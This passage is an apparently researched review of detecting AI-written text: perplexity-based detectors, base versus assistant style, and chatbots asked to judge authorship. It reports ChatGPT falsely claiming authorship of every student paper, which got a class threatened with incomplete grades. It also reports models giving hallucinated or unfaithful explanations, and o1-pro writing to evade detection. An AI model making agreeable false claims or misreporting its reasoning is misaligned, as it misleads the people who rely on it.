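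Narrower writing should also be easier to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model at each stage of training wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The other family's base model then scored the stories by average negative log probability per token, which is lower for more predictable text. Zephyr's base-model stories scored 2.105 nats per token. After supervised fine-tuning the score was 1.581, about 25% lower, so the typical probability of a token rose from 12% to 21%. Preference optimization barely changed the score. The score for OLMo-2's stories fell by 7 to 9%, again mainly because of supervised fine-tuning.

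Some of the change was specific to each model family. For each story, Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted the surprise score given by the family's base model from the score given by its fully trained model. For OLMo-2, the difference was +0.434 nats for the base model's stories, −0.121 for stories written after supervised fine-tuning, and −0.567 for those written after preference optimization. Each stage's stories were therefore more typical of the fully trained model than those of the stage before.

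A general chatbot style explains part of this, because Zephyr's models gave OLMo-2's stories similar scores (correlation 0.68). After the researchers subtracted the other family's scores, about two thirds of the change across stages remained for OLMo-2 and a little under half for Zephyr. These shares are somewhat uncertain because the first and last stages include models scoring their own stories. The assistants wrote more predictably than their base models, but the experiment included no human stories, so we can't tell from it which of them write more like people.

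### Base-model text and detectors

If a base model matched its training data perfectly, sampling from it at a temperature of 1 would produce text with the same statistics as that data, and no detector could tell the two apart. Real base models have imperfect probabilities, and people often sample from them at other temperatures. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three candidate words have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to 86%, 11% and 3%, and a temperature of 1.3 changes them to 62%, 24% and 14%.

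Low temperatures also make repetition worse, because a phrase that has already occurred twice is likely to occur again, and a low temperature makes it even more likely. High temperatures cause mistakes instead. When Nik Khah and Bahreini raised the temperature of the finished Zephyr model from 1.0 to 1.3, its stories became 0.77 nats per token more surprising, but some no longer made sense. One story said that a river had not existed for centuries and also that it was missing from a map by mistake.

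Ordinary changes in sampling leave few traces in the text of assistant-tuned models. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of two sampling methods had produced a reply by the assistant-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and none exceeded 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Sampling changes probably affect base-model text more, because a base model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens.

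Detectors do much worse on base-model text than on assistant text. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Llama-3-8B continue the first sentences of 256 human-written passages, then ran the continuations through the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero. *SPADE* (2026) tests an experimental detector on RAID, a public benchmark that includes base and assistant-tuned versions of several models.

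| Detector | Author of the text | Measure | Base | Assistant-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Llama-3-8B | Probability of "human" | 98.8% | 17.1% |
| GPTZero | Llama-3-8B | Probability of "human" | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| SPADE | Mistral | AUC | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| SPADE | MPT | AUC | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| SPADE | Cohere | AUC | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with Qwen3-8B, and also when an AI wrote the opening sentence. SPADE's AUC of almost 0.8 is well above chance, so base-model text contains some evidence of its origin. Pangram's scores could also reflect such evidence, even though its verdicts don't, if it gave real human text a probability of being human above 98.8%.

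Nearly all the AI text that people publish or collect for tests comes from assistants, so a detector or a language model can score well by recognizing assistant style rather than AI authorship in general. A system that relied on this style would miss base-model text and wrongly flag people who write like chatbots. A test that contains only human texts and chatbot replies would not reveal these errors. A better test would add base-model text and human text in an assistant-like style.

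The worked example in the previous section assumed that each token of AI text gives 0.02 nats of evidence for an AI author. Assistant text may well supply that much, but base-model text probably supplies much less. A base model continuing a human essay in ordinary prose would therefore show few of the familiar signs of AI writing, though repetition or errors could still identify its text.

### Which marks have faded and which are new

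Assistant style also changes from one model version to the next. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. Across model families, the average strength of 11 well-known signs of AI writing fell by 21 to 50% in newer versions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "AI words" such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often than human writers do, and em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT.

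New signs of AI writing have replaced the old ones. Astra uses corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people do, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often. An invented example is "The library was less a building and more a shared living room." The classical name for this kind of self-correction is epanorthosis. Dolan (2026) reports in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* that a recent preprint found early signs that models overuse it in some genres and underuse it in others.

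The marks of AI writing change quickly, and only 45% of those that Druck found in Astra or its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, appear in both. Some newer models write more like people than older ones do, and others less. The overall word use of Claude Opus 5 is closer to people's than Claude Opus 4's was, but Astra's is further away than that of the older GPT-4.1. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that the gap between people's word use and that of Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, is 19% smaller than for Opus 5. Even so, Graphite found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 uses at least twice as often as people do. All these figures come from articles that the models wrote from one fixed prompt, which did not ask them to sound human, so other genres and instructions could produce different marks.

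A language model can learn assistant style only from chatbots that existed when its developers collected the training data. A model whose data ended in 2024 could have learned that "delve" suggests an AI author. But if Astra uses the words well known as signs of AI writing 29% less often than people do, each one in an article is slight evidence that a person wrote it rather than Astra, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 for Astra relative to a human author.

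## What a model's token probabilities reveal

Assistant-tuned models write more predictably than base models. A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text it reads, so researchers can use a formula to combine these probabilities into a measure of how predictable the text is.

### Why machine text falls on likely tokens

The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of 1% has 4.6. If a model draws the next token from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals its entropy, H(p). If an author draws it from different probabilities h, the average surprise is the cross-entropy:

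−Σ h log p = H(h) + KL(h‖p)

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the author's and is never negative. Human text is therefore more surprising to the model than its own text when people's choices are at least as varied as the model's. A perfect base model would show no gap, but post-training and sampling that favors likely tokens create one.

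*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that human text has a much lower probability per token than the output of beam search, which searches for high-probability sequences. The paper suggests that people avoid the most likely words because they follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which discourage stating the obvious.

Sampling can remove the gap or reverse it. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 sampling settings. Average perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise, was 14.3 for the human texts, 2.6 for machine texts at a temperature of 0.5, and 38.1 for machine texts at a temperature of 1.0. A few incoherent texts could have inflated the last average, but under some settings detectors' AUC also fell from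 nearly 1 to 0.01, an almost complete reversal of their rankings. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) reports a similar reversal at temperatures above 1.2.

### Average probability and rank

The simplest score is the average log probability of a text's N tokens:

(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Higher token probabilities suggest that a machine wrote the text. A detector can also use each word's rank, which is its place in the model's list of candidates sorted by probability. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) describes a tool that colors a word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000, and purple below that. Machine-written text is mostly green and yellow.

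"GLTR: Statistical Detection and Visualization of Generated Text" presents a tool that colors each word by its rank among a language model's predictions. The paper compared 50 texts from each of three human and three machine sources. Words outside the model's top 100 predictions were 2.41 times as common in the human texts. A classifier that used the share of words in each color reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used average probability. Seeing the colors also raised 35 students' accuracy at detecting machine text from 54% to 72%. But one machine source was GPT-2 restricted to its 40 likeliest candidates at each step, which probably made the difference in ranks larger than ordinary sampling would have.

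### Comparing a text with its alternatives

A text's average probability depends on its subject as well as its author, so later methods compare the text with alternative versions of itself. DetectGPT, from Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, removes random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. After 100 such rewrites x̃, the score is

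d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

In practice, the researchers also divide d by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities. For example, a machine-written passage with a log probability of −300 nats would score 2 if its rewrites averaged −312 with a standard deviation of 6. With the same standard deviation, a human passage at −340 whose rewrites averaged −341 would score about 0.2. Rewriting machine text usually replaces likely words with less likely ones, but in human text the replacement may well be more likely than the original. Machine text therefore tends to lie near a local peak of the model's log probability, which is why the researchers call their measure "probability curvature".

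DetectGPT averaged an AUC of 0.97 on news articles generated by five models with up to 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.87 for the best older method. In these tests, the model that generated the articles also scored them, which is impossible when that model is unknown or its probabilities are unavailable.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the rewriting with a much cheaper step. Their method keeps the original text in place and draws alternatives for each word from a model's probabilities at that position. It then computes

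d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over 10,000 sets of alternatives. A single pass through the model supplies all the necessary probabilities, and in one comparison the running time fell from 22 hours to 4 minutes. If the same model draws and scores the alternatives, −μ is the sum of its entropies over the text. The top of the fraction then measures how much less surprising the text was than the model's own probabilities implied.

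Machine texts scored around 3 and human texts around 0. When other models scored text by ChatGPT and GPT-4, the AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.72 for DetectGPT. Texts sampled from exactly the probabilities used to score them would average 0. The positive scores must therefore come from more cautious sampling, differences between the models involved, or both.

### How Binoculars corrects for a surprising subject

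*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's reply to a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply is unremarkable given the request, but a detector has only the reply, and a capybara studying black holes is an unlikely subject without that context. Falcon, the open model used for scoring, gave the text an average surprise of 2.20 nats, well above the mean for both human and machine text, so a detector based on surprise alone would classify it as human.

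Their method, Binoculars, divides the surprise of the text by the surprise one would expect if a machine were writing at the same positions:

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

log PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ log M₁(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ M₁(v) log M₂(v)

L is the number of tokens, and M₁(v) and M₂(v) are the probabilities that two closely related models give to token v at position i. The denominator, called cross-perplexity, is the average negative log-probability that M₂ gives to tokens drawn from M₁. Hans and colleagues used the base and assistant-tuned versions of Falcon-7B. A text counts as machine-written if B is below 0.901. The capybara text scored 0.73.

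An invented example with four-word texts shows the correction. In the two ordinary texts, the model gives three candidate words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at every position. In the capybara text it is less certain, giving one candidate 40%, another 20% and four others 10% each. The example uses one model for both roles to keep the arithmetic short, so the expected surprise is the model's entropy.

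| Text | Probabilities of the words used | Average surprise | Expected surprise | Ratio | Fast-DetectGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, ordinary subject | 70%, 70%, 70%, 20% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.4 |
| Human, ordinary subject | 70%, 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.16 | 0.80 | 1.44 | −1.0 |
| Machine, capybara | 40%, 40%, 20%, 10% | 1.44 | 1.61 | 0.89 | 0.6 |

The capybara text has a higher average surprise than the text a person wrote, so it looks more human by that measure. The ratio groups it with the other machine text because the model was uncertain at those positions, where any choice would have been surprising. This correction is only partial, since nothing earlier in the text makes the first appearance of "capybara" predictable.

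Binoculars originally detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. That figure is now out of date, and the method's performance was already uneven in early 2024. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars detected about 90% of GPT-4 texts in an existing collection. But when they sent prompts from the same collection to GPT-4 in March 2024, Binoculars missed 75 of the 129 replies. It missed only 4 of 129 replies from Google's Gemini.

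### Results on newer benchmarks

In August 2026, Quaremba and colleagues compared their probes with these older methods on four benchmarks, using Llama-3-8B for scoring in most cases. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four parts of each benchmark.

| Texts | Average log probability | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL: papers, Reddit posts, reviews, news | 0.58–0.89 | 0.68–0.86 | 0.87–0.97 |
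| RAID: four families of generators | 0.69–0.79 | 0.74–0.89 | 0.90–0.95 |
| MultiSocial: social media in four languages | 0.58–0.79 | 0.63–0.79 | 0.71–0.81 |
| TSM: Wikipedia writing tasks | 0.43–0.52 | 0.43–0.61 | 0.49–0.63 |

Binoculars does well on DetectRL, even though some of the AI texts in that benchmark were produced with paraphrasing or other methods meant to evade detection. It does much worse on the Wikipedia tasks, where its AUC was 0.57 when the AI wrote an article's first paragraph, 0.49 when it extended a paragraph, 0.63 for summaries and 0.54 for changes of style. Each test had about 250 human and 250 AI texts, so the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.026. The results for extension and style are therefore consistent with guessing.

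In these tasks, the AI often works on human material. A paragraph that the AI has extended also contains a person's sentences, and a change of style may alter only a few words. The texts still contain evidence of their origin, and the formulas evidently miss much of it. RoBERTa, a small model that the researchers trained on 1,500 labeled examples per task, scored 0.75 to 0.94, and their linear probes scored higher.

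*SPADE* reports weaker results for Binoculars, with an average AUC of 0.73 on the EvoBench benchmark and 0.72 on RAID. Quaremba and colleagues also tested on RAID, so the choice of texts and scoring models probably matters a great deal. Plain average log probability had a higher AUC on RAID, 0.78, but with a threshold that flags 5% of human texts, it caught only 8% of AI texts, while Binoculars caught 37%. These detection rates matter more than AUC to someone deciding whether to accuse a student of cheating.

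Simple perplexity did better in *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, March 2026), which compared many kinds of detector on answers to questions by people, ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, with human and AI answers matched for length. Perplexity scores from five old models in the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families separated human from AI answers with AUCs from 0.89 to 0.93, and the size of the scoring model made little difference. With GPT-2 Small, the median perplexity was 44.3 for human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT's.

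Baidya and colleagues also tried subtracting a small model's log probability from a large one's. On ChatGPT's answers, the simplest version had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. A likely reason is that the median human and ChatGPT answers differ in log perplexity by almost as much under GPT-2 Small (1.36 nats) as under GPT-2 XL (1.42 nats), so subtracting one model's score from the other's removes nearly all of the difference. Binoculars avoids this by using the second model to estimate how surprising a machine's choices would be, not to score the words actually used.

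None of these tests includes the leading chatbots of late 2026, so a high AUC here may not carry over to them.

### What the missing prompt costs

The capybara example raises the question of how much a detector would gain from seeing the prompt. Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, had Llama 2 7B Chat summarize news articles, then scored the summaries with and without the prompt in front. The prompt affected the probabilities of the summary's words, but its own words did not count towards the score. For all ten methods, it raised the AUC by at least 0.1:

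| Method | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.47 | 0.998 |
| DetectGPT | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Binoculars | 0.88 | 0.999 |

The methods that compare each word with the model's predictions had the smallest drop in performance when the prompt was missing, as expected from the capybara argument. But comparing results with and without the prompt exaggerates its value, because only the AI texts received one, and it contained the whole article. Summaries repeat names and phrases from their source, so human summaries would also be more predictable if the article came before them. Part of the gain from including the prompt therefore comes from separating texts that have their source attached from texts that don't. A fairer test would put the same article before both the human and AI summaries.

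*SPADE* placed a made-up prompt, "Make this text more formal and professional:", in front of texts and measured how much it changed their log probability. With three scoring models, this change separated human and AI texts better than the log probability itself did. Not all the AI texts had been written with that prompt, so it probably helps by making assistant-like writing more likely in general.

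### Human writing that looks predictable

These methods measure whether a language model could easily have produced a text, which is sometimes true of text written by people. Famous documents are the clearest case, because a model trained on many copies of them can reproduce them almost word for word. Hans and colleagues ran 11 famous texts and excerpts through Binoculars, and three fell on the machine side of the threshold, including the US Constitution at 0.76 and Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech at 0.81.

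Dividing by the expected surprise helps with memorized text, but not always enough. Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" has an average surprise of only 1.12 nats, against 3.30 for an unreleased Dylan song. Binoculars scores them 0.92 and 1.01, so it classifies both as human-written, though "Blowin' in the Wind" passes only narrowly.

Formulaic writing causes a similar problem even when the particular text hasn't been memorized. Almost any author continues "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6", and much of a standard contract or form letter is nearly as predictable. Average surprise is therefore low whether a person or a model wrote the text. Binoculars compares surprise with a baseline that is also low in such places, but a word gives almost no evidence about its author when it is the only sensible choice.

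People writing in a second language may also use fewer and more common words and constructions, which would make their text more predictable. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48 to 76% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for English learners as human, both in their original form and after grammar correction. This is encouraging, but the essays were different from those in the earlier study, so the result doesn't show how Binoculars would do on the exam essays.

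In languages that its scoring models handle poorly, such as Urdu, Binoculars rarely flags human text but misses much of the machine text. Random strings of tokens also score as human, with an average of 1.35, because a trained model would almost never produce them.

### Why these scores do not require an author-type variable

GPT-2 Small's perplexity is lower for ChatGPT's answer than for the human one in about 91% of pairs. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so its training data contained no ChatGPT answers and gave it no reason to learn a variable for that kind of author. It only had to learn which words usually follow which. ChatGPT chooses such words more consistently than people do, so its answers tend to have lower perplexity.

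Researchers turn those probabilities into a verdict outside the model by choosing a formula, setting a threshold and deciding that low surprise means "AI". When sampling at a high temperature makes machine text more surprising than human text, the same formula misclassifies it, even though the text may be full of mistakes no person would make. A model could still contain a variable for author type, and it is reasonable to look for one because assistant-tuned models have lower entropy on their own text, but a good detection score is not evidence that the variable exists.

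A text's probability under a single model is also not the likelihood ratio of Bayes' rule, which needs one probability for an AI author and another for a human author. *SPADE* comes closer to that. Its developers leave the scoring model unchanged and learn two artificial prompts, c_AI and c_human, made of numbers instead of words. The score is

log p(text | c_AI) − log p(text | c_human)

With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, the method's average AUC was 0.98 on EvoBench and 0.96 on RAID's assistant-tuned models. The right context can therefore make an unchanged model predict AI text better than human text, or the reverse. But the developers found both contexts by training on labeled texts, so the result doesn't show that the model would infer either context from an ordinary essay, or that the words "a human wrote this" would have the same effect as c_human.

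## Asking older and smaller chatbots directly

Most people who wonder whether an AI wrote a text paste it into a chatbot and ask, rather than look at token probabilities. In May 2023, an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce did this with his students' final assignments. According to NBC 5's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments*, he tested each paper twice, ChatGPT responded that it had written every one, and he told the class they would all receive an incomplete grade. The university said that nobody failed or missed graduation because of it, although the story spread as one about a professor who had failed his students. One student admitted to using ChatGPT in the course, several received their grades, and others chose to write a new assignment. The instructor later reversed his position, as KETR reported in *ChatGPT episode at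 A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023).

ChatGPT had no way to look up whether it had written the papers. Writing an essay doesn't change a chatbot's parameters, and a new conversation contains nothing from other users' conversations. When asked "Did you write this?", it could therefore only judge the style of the text. OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* says that ChatGPT's answers to such questions are "random and have no basis in fact." But random answers would have cleared some of the papers, and ChatGPT said yes every time, which looks more like a tendency to agree.

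### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Bhattacharjee and Liu (2023), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, ran one of the early systematic tests. They used TuringBench, a collection of news articles by people and by 19 older language models, from GPT-1 to GPT-3. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "Is the following generated by an AI or written by a human", pasted in the article, and sorted the replies into "human", "AI" and "unclear". GPT-3.5 received test sets of about 2,000 articles, and GPT-4 received the first 500.

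GPT-3.5 recognized fewer than half of the AI articles from most of the 19 models, and it called only about 4% of the human articles AI-written. GPT-4 flagged 97 to 100% of the AI articles, but it also flagged more than 95% of the human ones.

When GPT-3.5 judged a text to be human-written, that was only weak evidence that a person had written it. Bhattacharjee and Liu had GPT-3.5 write articles from real headlines and then judge them. It recognized 2 out of 2,000 as AI-written and called more than half of them human. It called at most 96% of human articles human, so that verdict raised the odds of a human author over GPT-3.5 by less than a factor of two. Bhattacharjee and Liu suggest using GPT-3.5 to identify human texts because it was usually right about them, but a judge that always answered "human" would also be right about them.

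GPT-4 correctly identified almost all the human articles from the New York Times and the human film reviews, so it did not lean towards "AI" on every dataset. Bhattacharjee and Liu suspect that TuringBench's human articles contain stray characters left over from data collection. If so, GPT-4 treated messy formatting as stronger evidence of AI than GPT-3.5's actual prose, since it flagged only about 38% of the articles GPT-3.5 had written.

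### How a habitual answer hides what a model can tell

A model's yes-or-no answer depends on both the evidence in the text and any bias the model has toward one answer. Suppose the evidence favors an AI author by 0.5 nats, and the model is biased toward "no" by 2 nats whatever the question. For the question "Did an AI write this?", the log-odds of "yes" are 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, a probability of 18%. For "Did a human write this?", they are −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, a probability of 8%.

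The model answers "no" both times, and both answers can't be true of a text with a single author. Asking the question both ways reveals the model's tendency to answer "no" and lets researchers correct for it. Half the difference between the two scores, (−1.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 0.5 nats, is the evidence from the text alone. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model mistakes AI text for human writing, and one who asked only the second would conclude that it mistakes human text for AI writing.

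The models' one-word answers also often depended on the order of the options, so Laubrock asked about every text twice, once with "human or AI" and once with "AI or human", and averaged the scores.

Even a stronger model's verdicts can greatly understate how well it can tell AI text from human text. In a pilot test, Laubrock had four commercial models judge short German chat messages and rate their confidence, using five versions of the prompt. None of them labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI-written, although two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had generated those messages. Yet Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated human from AI messages with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. The AUC was 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.20 to 0.34, below chance, for GPT-5.4-mini.

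### Small open models in 2026

Small open models still have these problems. In March 2026, Baidya and colleagues tested six such models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the question-and-answer texts from their perplexity tests. For the open models, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. GPT-4o mini instead rated seven features of each text, such as hedging and personal voice, and averaged the ratings. The table gives AUCs, first without and then with a few labeled examples in the prompt.

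| Model | ChatGPT's answers | Mistral-7B's answers | ChatGPT's, with examples | Mistral-7B's, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
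| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The two smallest models scored close to chance. Size alone doesn't explain the other models' results, since Llama 2 13B did better than the newer and slightly larger Qwen2.5 14B. The models also received different questions. Llama 3.1 8B had to say whether an AI wrote the text, while Llama 2 13B had to say whether a human did, so the table compares prompts as well as models.

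Llama 2 13B tended to answer "no" whatever the text, so Baidya and colleagues reworded the question. They also measured the model's average preference over 50 prompts and subtracted it from every score. The model's AUC was between 0.36 and 0.71 before these changes and 0.81 after them. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't affect AUC, so most of the gain must come from the new wording, which also presented the task as research on writing styles.

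Labeled examples made all five of the larger models worse, possibly because models tend to be influenced by the label of the last example. Laubrock varied that label in a similar test for this reason. That influence would add noise and push the AUC towards 0.5, but it doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 14B fell to 0.32.

Having the model analyze the text before answering gave mixed results. Llama 2 13B's score rose to 0.88 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.90 on Mistral's, but each score is based on only 30 texts, 15 per class. The standard error is about 0.06, so the improvement could be luck. GPT-4o mini's scores fell to 0.81 and 0.77. Detection using perplexity under GPT-2 Small, a model about a tenth the size of TinyLlama, had worked about as well on these texts as the best result in the table.

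### A third answer and three kinds of flawed explanation

Forcing a choice between "human" and "AI" hides a model's uncertainty, so some researchers allow a third answer. In *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four Llama and Qwen models. They took 1,000 human texts from a public benchmark and had each model write 1,000 texts with similar themes, structure and style. Every model then judged the human texts and all six sets of AI texts, and explained each verdict.

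The researchers scored the verdicts by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly with the share of target texts the model caught. Guessing scores about 50 when the classes are the same size. When only two answers were allowed, GPT-4o averaged 65.0, and the weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, averaged 51.8. Five of the six models did best on AI texts they had written themselves, although they were asked only whether an AI had written each text. A later section covers self-attribution tests, which ask models whether they wrote a text themselves.

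Adding an "undecided" option raised scores by 5.6% on average. GPT-4o's score rose from 73.5 to 79.7 on a sample of its own texts and human ones. This gain is hard to interpret because the correct answers also changed. Three co-authors, who knew where each text came from, voted on which texts to label "undecided". Models got credit for matching that label, and the texts the co-authors found hardest to place no longer counted as human or AI. Qwen2-72B chose "undecided" often, especially for AI texts, while Llama 3.3 70B still tended to answer "human".

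The same co-authors checked the explanations and found three kinds of flaw:

- **Inaccurate features.** The model relies on something that doesn't indicate who wrote the text. One explanation gave "The book were interesting" as a sign of AI because machines supposedly make such grammatical mistakes.
- **Hallucinations.** The model describes something that isn't there, such as repetitive sentences in a passage that has none.
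- **Incorrect reasoning.** The conclusion doesn't follow. One explanation said that a formal tone suggests a human author, added that AI can imitate this tone, and concluded that the text was AI-written.

Inaccurate features were by far the most common flaw in the explanations. Flawed explanations often came with correct verdicts. GPT-4o was right about 78 of 100 human texts, but the co-authors rejected its explanation for 37 of those 78. A teacher therefore can't check a chatbot's accusation by asking for its reasons. Even a sensible explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Some models, for example, cited a text's date without relying on it.

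### GPT-4o and o1 beside people who use chatbots for writing

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer compared chatbots with human readers on 300 English nonfiction articles. Half came from American newspapers, magazines and a news agency, and for each of these a model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The articles came in five batches of 60, which became harder to judge. OpenAI's o1-pro wrote the AI articles in the last batch, with instructions to avoid known signs of AI writing.

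The human experts were five freelancers who often used language models for writing or editing. They received no training or feedback. For each judge, the table shows the percentage of AI articles caught in each batch and the overall percentage of human articles wrongly flagged.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding AI signs | Human articles flagged |
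|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 100 | 93 | 100 | 57 | 7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 63 | 33 | 97 | 17 | 0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning with a guidebook | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 3 | 10.7 |
| o1, zero-shot | 93 | 67 | 97 | 40 | 20 | 5.3 |
| Majority of five frequent users | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 0 |

GPT-4o did far better on ordinary AI articles than GPT-3.5 did in 2023, and accuracy kept rising with newer models. It did much worse on o1-pro's articles. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it labeled fewer articles as AI-written, which lowered its false-positive rate but made it miss most of Claude's articles.

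The guidebook listed the signs that the human experts looked for. It helped GPT-4o detect ordinary o1-pro articles but not the last batch, which is unsurprising because o1-pro had used the same guidebook to learn what to avoid. The experts' majority vote still caught all 30 articles in that batch. The experts also considered qualities that are harder to put into rules, such as whether an article was original or its quotations sounded like real speech.

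### Why studies of human readers disagree

Many studies find that people can hardly tell AI-written text from human-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found no reliable difference between the ratings of human and AI text. This held for all six models that produced the AI texts, including small ones. But in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) report that 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages.

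These studies had very different participants. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human performance, so their 19 annotators were all native speakers with a background in language technology and experience of AI text. Loth and colleagues' participants averaged about two judgments each, so they had little practice.

The tasks differed too. In most of Wang and colleagues' tests, annotators saw a human text and an AI text side by side and picked the human one. This is easier than judging one text, and a habit of answering "human" can't affect the result. If the evidence for human and AI texts follows bell curves of equal width, 87.6% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts for an unbiased judge. In some tests, annotators also saw labeled examples first.

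Accuracy also varied by genre. Wang and colleagues' annotators scored 100% on Russian news but 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, even when shown the texts in pairs. On single Arabic tweets, accuracy was 50.1%. Only one person judged each of these three sets, so the differences may partly reflect the annotators. Wang and colleagues also list an earlier study, from 2024, that found 57% accuracy on news written by GPT-3.5 and 78% on social media comments written by the same model.

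Russell and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that experience matters, because experts and inexperienced readers judged the same 60 articles. The four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, yet they were nearly as confident as the experts. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words chatbots overuse. They also expected people to write more correctly than machines, when the reverse is true. Nine readers are too few to show how common such skill is among frequent users.

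Some of this skill depends on which model wrote the text. One of the five experts took contractions and slang as signs of a human author and caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches. But o1-pro writes more informally, and the same expert caught only 17% of its ordinary articles and none of those written to avoid AI signs. Another expert, who had never used Claude, caught 80% of its articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in that batch.

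## Asking frontier models directly

During 2026, direct questioning went from an unreliable way to detect AI text to one of the best. In May, somebody accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine as naive. The accusation came to nothing. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months early. By November, frontier models, the most capable available, could identify AI text about as well as a trained detector.

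### A test of 72 models on prose and ideas

The 72 models came from 13 developers, who released them between July 2024 and November 2026. The prompt asked who had come up with a text's ideas and, separately, who had written its prose. The model had to list its observations with quotations and weigh them against each other. It then estimated, from 0 to 1, the share of the ideas and the share of the prose that came from AI. An estimate of 0.5 or more counted as "AI". The texts came from 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web pages and academic writing, and averaged about 750 words. Ten models judged all 36,427 documents, and all 72 judged a sample of 860.

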